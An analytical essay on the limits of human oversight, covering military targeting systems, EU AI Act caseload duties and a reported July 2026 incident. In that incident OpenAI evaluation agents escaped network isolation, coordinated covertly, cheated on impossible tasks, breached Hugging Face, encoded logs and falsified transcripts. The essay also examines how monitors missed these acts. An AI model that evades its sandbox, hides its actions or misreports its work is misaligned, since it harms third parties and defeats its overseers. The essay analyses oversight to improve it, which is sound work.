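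Sahoo has developers assign the scores and procurement agencies verify them. But a fixed score will sometimes be badly wrong, because the same action can have very different consequences in different circumstances. Sending coordinates to the artillery, for example, is harmless in an exercise but may be fatal in combat. Developers may also prefer low scores, because an agent that rarely stops is easier to sell.

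The framework is a proposal, and Sahoo tests it only on an invented mission. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibration and could overload operators, and that an enemy could feed the system false data to make agents stop working. The framework also lets commanders renew a budget that has run out. If renewal took 20 seconds and involved no new evidence, it would have the same weakness as the approvals B. described.

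One remedy would be to limit the number of strikes to what the available time for review allows. A commander with an hour a day for checks that take ten minutes each could authorise at most six strikes a day. To approve more, the commander would have to find another qualified reviewer or openly lower the standard of review.

### When waiting also does permanent harm

The best argument for fast decisions comes from air defence. Suppose a ship detects a missile 15 kilometres away, flying towards it at 300 metres a second, so that it will hit in 50 seconds. If the radar needs 5 seconds to confirm the track and an interceptor needs 20 to reach the missile, the crew has 25 seconds to decide. Choosing to hold a ten-minute review would mean letting the missile hit the ship, and deaths on board would be as irreversible as deaths caused by a wrong shot.

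People can still exercise judgment here, but they have to do it earlier, by deciding when to switch on the automatic mode, which area it covers, and what speed and course make an object a threat. Directive 3000.09 allows for this by exempting certain supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks from its special senior review, provided the targets they select are objects, not people.

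Even in air defence, where crews have little time to decide, a fast decision can be wrong if the threat has been misidentified. In March 2003, a US Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. A British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had held their fire. The inquiry also noted that the army trained such crews to react quickly and trust the system.

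The case for exercising judgment in advance is weaker for Lavender than for missile defense, because membership of an armed group is often a matter of opinion, while a missile has a measurable speed and course. One of Abraham's sources asked whether someone who helps Hamas without drawing a salary is an operative. The military did check a sample before relying on Lavender, but it changed the threshold after the check, which is like widening the definition of a missile after the tests.

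Planned strikes on people at home rarely have such a short deadline. The officers said the military chose homes because it could find people there easily, and that it usually attacked at night. A man who sleeps at home tonight will often be there tomorrow. If the military waits a day, he may join the fighting or disappear, but it will have other chances to stop him and may learn that someone else is carrying his phone.

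Some planned operations become urgent, for example when a crew is about to launch a rocket, or when a commander who has been in hiding for months appears for a few minutes. In the first case, an immediate attack may save lives, and the launcher is strong evidence of what the target is. The second case is harder because the chance may not return and the identification may be weak. Staff can do most of the work on such a case beforehand, leaving only the person's identity and the presence of civilians to check in the final minutes. If they can't establish these in time, the law's presumption of civilian status favours not attacking.

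## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Unlike an officer who approves a strike, OpenAI did not know there was a decision to make when its agents attacked Hugging Face for more than two days in July 2026. The company needed another week to realise that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many of them found a way to exchange messages, and some got online and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In a technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running with reduced safeguards.

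### Who noticed, and when

All times here are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed, and how |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left their first message for other agents on a shared OpenAI server | Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
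| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared server until it failed | A second alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of the server. They took it offline and rebuilt it |
| 8 July | Got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, through AI-assisted monitoring. It cut off access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
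| 19 July | Took over more of OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 |

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced some because the attacker had used them. Willison points out that OpenAI learned of its role in the breach from this reply.

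The first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal data came at 04:38 on 11 July, nine days before OpenAI connected the breach to its agents. During that time Hugging Face reported the attack to the police and brought in outside specialists, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI publicly admitted its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

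The best chance to prevent the attack came on 27 June, two weeks before the first leak. The staff on call knew which evaluation was responsible and that its agents were using the server as a message board. They also had plenty of time, so a shortage of reading time does not explain why they let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. It has not disclosed how many similar alerts its staff handled that month, or how many were harmless, so outsiders can't tell whether the decision was careless or typical.

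noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that several of Hugging Face's security tools also raised alerts, but these did not receive a high enough priority for anyone to see the whole attack while it was happening. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. The three OpenAI alerts in the table also came on a Saturday or Sunday, though OpenAI does not say whether this slowed its response.

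On 19 July, staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alert, too late to prevent the agents from reading 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. The agents had read them within two hours and 40 minutes of the alert. Staff could replace the secrets afterwards, but this could not undo the earlier access.

Detection and notification took much longer in a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place on 18 June 2026. OpenAI became aware of it in August, 44 to 74 days later, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, another 10 to 40 days after that. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI passed on what it knew the day it found the connection, so almost all the delay was in noticing. In the Medicare case, part of the delay came after OpenAI knew, and faster detection would not have shortened that part.

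### More records than anyone could read

OpenAI asked three outside investigators to study what the agents had done. Two work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack.

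At 30 seconds each, reading 70,000 items would take one person 583 hours, or almost 15 working weeks. To keep up as the agents wrote them, OpenAI would have needed almost five people reading day and night, or about 20 employees working 40-hour weeks. Thirty seconds is also a low estimate, because about 6,000 of the items were whole files, and the messages were strings of abbreviations that the investigators found hard to interpret without a lot of context.

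Besides the messages, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which made up the larger part of the record. Each contained one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. Many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If each had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, reading one at 250 words a minute would take 50 hours. Reading all of them would take 65,000 hours, or more than 32 years of full-time work. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. At eight hours a day, they could together have read about a quarter of the messages, or about three transcripts of that length.

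Hugging Face had a smaller version of the same problem. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its engineers, who recovered about 17,600 actions that the attacker took over four and a half days. According to noze, the busiest day had 7,677 actions, an average of one every 11 seconds. If each check took 90 seconds, keeping up that day would have required eight people working around the clock.

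Much of the record was also unreadable at first because the agents had encoded it, a problem that hiring more readers would not have solved. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that decoding later revealed. Hugging Face's engineers list "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret" among the main difficulties of such attacks (quoted in Willison 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*).

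### Using AI to read what AI wrote

Both investigations therefore gave most of the reading to AI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that this let the company do in hours what would have taken days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. It advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before an emergency leaves them no time to do so.

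Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed other agents, to search the records and pick out passages for people to read. The work used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided. 65,000 hours of human reading would cost almost $6 million at the $90 an hour that Mercor advertises for its professionals. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators' final report has 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

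The investigators used random samples to check some of their conclusions. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, although some of each agent's activity was missing. A sample of 100 can only just support that figure, because even if they had traced all 100 messages, the true share could be as low as 97%.

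In another sample, 9 of 30 agents (30%) had received work that originated with one particularly active coordinator. This estimate is less precise because the sample was so small, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 49%.

Neither sample tests whether the AI read the transcripts correctly, and it sometimes misread them. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's attempt to slip a malicious change into Hugging Face's code but did not make clear that the attempt was malicious and deceptive.

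The agents had also falsified parts of their own records. An AI classifier found clear evidence of this in 96 transcripts, but it missed at least one case that the investigators already knew about. The falsifications they found were small tests and easy to recognise, but more skilful ones would be harder to find.

Wijk and colleagues expect that errors remain, and say they are less confident than they would be about an incident simple enough for people to investigate by hand. They also can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled them. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model, so in a sense it was investigating itself. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied, but doubt they would have detected it if it had.

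Readers on the forum LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* also appeared, criticised the terms of the investigation. OpenAI set the dates it covered, which left out the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigators had agreed with OpenAI to answer only seven questions, and the company could remove non-public information from the report. One reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access the NTSB has after a transport accident. The criticism of the scope is fair, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them a much larger set of transcripts for the last visit. The investigators also say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

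A wider scope would have given the three investigators even more to read. They could have learned more about how reliable their AI was at reading transcripts by planting known events in a few of them and counting how many it found, much as Anthropic tested people with dangerous commands. That would have taken hours instead of years, and it would have let them quantify errors that they could only describe.

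### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's most important change is that it expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false. The alerts come from automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, which OpenAI is extending with the goal of covering every model that can use tools. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

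On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a compelling reason to stop it. Under the new rule, it would stop unless someone had a compelling reason to let it continue. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, after it knew what to look for, and doesn't say how many false alarms the system would have raised. The alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and in June they did not act on an alert.

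Whether the 30-minute rule is workable will depend on how often the monitor raises false alarms. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments. Suppose 20,000 agents run in a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000. At up to 30 minutes each, staff would need up to ten hours to resolve the 20 alerts. If the monitor wrongly flags one in 100, the 200 alerts would take up to 100 hours, enough to occupy four people around the clock. An overloaded team would have to pause a lot of harmless research. That is safer than letting every run continue, but it would also put staff under pressure to dismiss alerts quickly.

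A reader on LessWrong argued that a person could receive the right alert in time and still not understand it. Someone who handles alerts from hundreds or thousands of agents will see AI-written summaries instead of transcripts, and the summaries may present an agent's behaviour too favourably, as the investigators found. Coordination between agents may also not be obvious from any one transcript.

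OpenAI has also barred its riskiest workloads from connecting to the internet, even indirectly through another service. Two separate layers of network controls enforce this, which gives staff more time to notice an agent that gets past one of them. Because agents had already defeated restrictions that OpenAI considered adequate, it also plans to have its own models test the new ones regularly.

OpenAI could have prevented much of the activity with a simpler measure, by setting aside the tasks that no model had ever solved and running them later under closer supervision. ExploitGym had 198 such tasks out of 898, and many of them were probably impossible. They were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not succeed honestly kept looking for ways to cheat. An expert who spent an hour examining each of the 198 tasks would need five weeks,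 a third of the time needed to read the messages once, and an hour would not always be enough to tell an impossible task from a very hard one. Setting all of them aside would have required no reading, and running them later would have kept the hardest tasks, which are valuable for measuring a model's limits.

### What a pause buys

Pausing the agents gives overseers time to catch up, but how much this helps depends on how they use the time. OpenAI's two pauses in July had very different results.

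The first began on 5 July, when staff took the shared server offline. They removed a password that many agents had shared, blocked the weak points they had found and reported a flaw to the server's manufacturer. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

The staff had repaired the server without dealing with the behaviour that led agents to attack it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered, although on-call staff had identified it a week earlier. The leaders might have learned this from one conversation with the on-call staff, without anyone reading thousands of messages. Requiring someone to explain the agents' behaviour before evaluations resumed would have made that conversation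 more likely.

The second pause began on 19 July and was much broader. OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, shut down the research model's known workloads by 23 July, and on 25 July stopped all training and use of that model and others derived from it. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July. Staff used the time to rebuild the affected systems, reconstruct what had happened, search for other weaknesses and bring in outside investigators. OpenAI now decides separately for each kind of work whether a model may run again, and under what restrictions.

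But this pause also limited what people could learn. OpenAI encrypted the research model and withdrew it from its researchers, so Wijk and colleagues could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack or test how it behaved under other conditions. Withdrawing the model was sensible while OpenAI's systems were insecure, but a few supervised experiments after they were secured might have explained more than much more written analysis would.

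In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slowing AI development as a whole to gain "an extra year or two". People could use that time to improve their oversight tools and train more staff before the volume of work grows further. With made-up rates for illustration, suppose that agents' output doubles every year while oversight capacity grows by 20%. After two years, each piece of work gets 36% of the attention it gets today. If output instead takes two years to double, each piece gets 72%. Slowing down therefore delays the shortage but doesn't end it unless capacity eventually grows as fast as output.

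There are serious arguments against slowing down. A company that slows alone may lose its lead to a less careful one, leaving a smaller share of the most capable systems under good oversight. Defenders also need capable models, as Hugging Face did when it had to decode thousands of actions quickly. And some weaknesses appear only when agents are running, so overseers might learn little about the next generation of models during a long halt.

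The first argument is strong against a company acting alone but much weaker against a verifiable agreement that covers its competitors. The other two are better reasons to continue some work than to continue all of it at full speed. OpenAI could have stopped ExploitGym on 27 June without slowing the rest of its research, and preventing the attack on Hugging Face would have been well worth delaying one evaluation by a few days.

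## Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Some have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits, border control and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). Others are parts of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts. The Act excludes military AI, leaves cars mainly to vehicle law and does not list ordinary coding agents, so these rules would not apply to systems like Lavender, driverless taxis or, in most uses, Claude Code.

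### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 tells the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, lists what overseers must be able to do. Here is the list applied to an officer who reviews an AI system's recommendations on benefit claims:

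| The overseer must be able to | For the benefits officer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Know that it handles irregular incomes badly, and notice a sudden rise in refusals |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a recommended refusal can look more convincing than the evidence is |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of fraud or something else |
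| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Grant a claim that the system would refuse |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | Return pending claims to staff without cutting off existing payments |

The provider must make all this possible "as appropriate and proportionate". It can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 14 does not generally require a person to check every output.

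Remote biometric identification has a stricter rule. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their mistakes are independent, only one false match in 100 gets past both. If the second person simply countersigns, one in ten still gets through and the second check wastes time. Real pairs will usually fall in between, because the same blurred photograph can mislead both people. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to someone's detention.

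According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

### When the duties apply

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so companies should not expect another extension if the standards are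 late again.

Systems already on the market before these dates come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus clarifies that a provider can keep selling new units of an unchanged model. A bank could therefore use an old credit-scoring system for years without any duty under the Act to assign competent overseers. But systems intended for public authorities, including the one in the benefits example, must comply by 2 August 2030.

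The Omnibus also relaxed a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Omnibus did not change the requirement that overseers be competent and trained, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

The Commission has to issue guidelines on how to apply both articles, but by early December 2026 it does not appear to have done so. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover which systems are high-risk, not how to oversee them. They do clarify, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes, that adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The guidelines the Commission published in November, discussed in Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026),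 cover chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated content.

The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes a questionnaire that certain deployers will use to assess an AI system's effects on people's rights before they start using the system. The Act requires this assessment to describe how people will oversee the system, so the Commission could add a question about how many cases each overseer will handle.

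### Fifty cases a day or five hundred

Neither article sets a minimum time per decision, a maximum caseload or a limit on an overseer's hours. General EU working-time law limits most employees to an average of 48 hours a week and entitles them to a break if they work more than six hours in a day, but it does not limit how many cases an employer can assign during those hours.

Suppose the benefits officer has seven hours a day for reviewing claims. With 50 claims, that leaves 8.4 minutes for each. With 500, it leaves about 50 seconds. The difference grows if the officer has to justify overriding the system:

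| | 50 claims a day | 500 claims a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time per claim | 8.4 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Time per claim if the officer overrides 5% and spends ten minutes explaining each override | 7.9 minutes | 20 seconds |

With 500 claims, the 25 explanations take more than four of the seven hours. Each override uses up the time for about 12 other claims, so an officer who falls behind has a strong reason to agree with the system.

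Both officers could have the same training, authority and override button. A court or regulator could still decide that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" in 50 seconds a case, or that "necessary support" includes enough time. The deployer might reply that Article 26 preserves its freedom to organise its resources. That defence looks weak, because this freedom covers how the deployer implements the oversight measures and does not obviously extend to making them impossible. The duties are not yet in force, so no court has had to decide.

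The provider could settle the matter by stating a maximum caseload in its instructions, which the deployer would then have to follow. But it has little commercial reason to do so, because a product limited to 50 claims per officer a day needs ten times as many officers as a rival that allows 500. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act relies too heavily on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The analysis also considers the duty to make overseers aware of the bias hard to enforce. Awareness wouldn't help much here, since an officer who knows about the bias would still have only 50 seconds for each claim.

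Article 14 doesn't require a person to check every output, so the agency could have the officer examine 50 of the 500 claims properly. But EU data protection law generally restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, which gives organisations a reason to put a person's name on every decision. Where the law allows it, the agency could let the system grant straightforward claims and send the officer only the proposed refusals. If there are 50 refusals, the officer has 8.4 minutes for each. The officer's time would also go to the decisions where mistakes are harder to undo. The agency can often recover a payment it should not have made, but a family that loses its home while waiting for an appeal may not get it back.

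### Which conditions a heavy caseload defeats

In a 2024 paper, Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, summarise them as follows:

- causal power, the means to intervene and reduce a risk;
- epistemic access, enough knowledge to recognise the risk and know what to do about it;
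- self-control, being in command of one's own actions, which fatigue or alcohol can prevent;
- fitting intentions, the motivation to do the job properly.

An officer with a heavy caseload loses epistemic access almost immediately. The evidence that a refusal is wrong may be on page 12 of the claimant's file, and an officer with 50 seconds will not read that far. Self-control is likely to weaken later, as the officer tires. Fitting intentions depend more on the employer. Someone who wants to be fair may stop trying after a few months of missed targets, and sooner if a manager praises the fastest reviewer. Causal power is affected least, since the override button still works on the 500th claim, although using it becomes harder.

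Article 14 is most specific about the stop button and the information the system supplies. It does much less to address fatigue or poorly chosen targets, which are largely under the deployer's control.

Faas and colleagues asked groups of experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each, and were told that university rules required a human overseer. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline grades. Some also liked to pick tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which may keep overseers motivated but does little to help students whose answers are hard to judge. The study was qualitative, so it does not show which approach would catch the most errors.

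### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, made the best-known argument against such rules in a 2022 article, "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms". He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. Research suggested that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often override it when it is right. If so, the rules do not provide the intended protection.

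Green argued that human oversight requirements also do harm. A government can answer criticism of a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, so the requirement helps to legitimise a system that the government should perhaps not use at all. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. Gaube and colleagues have a similar concern about an "illusion of human control", in which overseers, like the officer with 500 claims, are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so.

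Much of the later evidence supports Green, including the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved and the 20-second checks of Lavender's targets. But these results show only that particular arrangements fail. The mammogram readers in England, who set their own pace, kept up their detection rate. Abolishing the oversight duty would also remove the requirement that somebody have the authority to reverse a wrong refusal or switch the system off.

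Green proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify its use, show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and obtain public approval. This is compatible with keeping Article 14. But when nobody has evidence that the oversight works, Green would keep the system out of use, while the Act lets the deployer go ahead once it has met the formal requirements. Green's position is better for decisions that are hard to reverse.

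### Testing overseers with planted errors

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to demanding experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that there is an override button and that an officer who reviews claims attended a course, but the result would be the same whether the officer had 50 claims to review or 500.

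The agency could test its officers by mixing invented claims, each with a wrong recommendation attached, into the ordinary queue. It would record how many of the errors the officers caught and remove the invented claims before they had any effect. By repeating the test at 50, 100 and 200 claims a day, the agency could find the highest caseload at which officers still catch an acceptable share, and make that the limit. It would also need to count how often officers override correct recommendations.

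Testing officers with planted errors would not take much time. At 8.4 minutes per claim, 50 claims take seven hours, or 42 minutes per officer in a team of ten. If officers catch 40 of the 50 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%, which is precise enough to distinguish good oversight from approving claims without checking them.

The result would cover only the kinds of mistake the agency thought to plant. If it planted too many, officers would become more alert than they normally are. If managers used the results to punish individuals, officers would focus on spotting the tests. When a whole team misses most of the errors, the caseload is a more likely cause than individual carelessness.

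The two articles don't explicitly require such a test, but the Commission could recommend one in its guidelines. This would give "effectively" a measurable meaning without requiring the same review time for a benefit claim as for a medical scan.

### What aviation law limits

The law already limits how long some employers can rely on a worker's attention. EU rules normally allow an airline pilot a flight duty period of at most 13 hours. The limit is lower for duties that start late in the day or at night, and it falls as the number of flights rises, to nine hours for ten flights. Pilots may also spend no more than 60 hours on duty in seven days.

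The approach would transfer well to AI oversight. A regulator sets the limits, so an airline can't gain an advantage by exhausting its crews, and inspectors can check compliance against records. The limits reflect how demanding the day is as well as how long it lasts. But the figures themselves would be of no use, because an officer who rushes through 500 claims in seven hours is well within every limit for pilots. Hours are a reasonable measure of a pilot's load because a pilot flies one aircraft at a time, whereas software can send an officer many more cases without lengthening the day.

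Airport security is a closer comparison, and EU law there already combines limits on watching time with planted errors. Under the rules, staff who examine X-ray images of cabin baggage should normally review a continuous flow of images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then do something else for at least ten minutes. The same rules provide for software that inserts fictitious threats into the images.

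Copying only the 20-minute limit could leave the benefits officer with less time for each claim. If the officer spent ten minutes of every half hour away from the screen, 4 hours and 40 minutes would remain for reviewing claims, and the time for each of the 500 claims would fall from 50 seconds to 34. The limit would help only if it came with a cap on cases. At 8.4 minutes a claim, the officer could review 33 a day, and the agency would need 15 officers for all 500.
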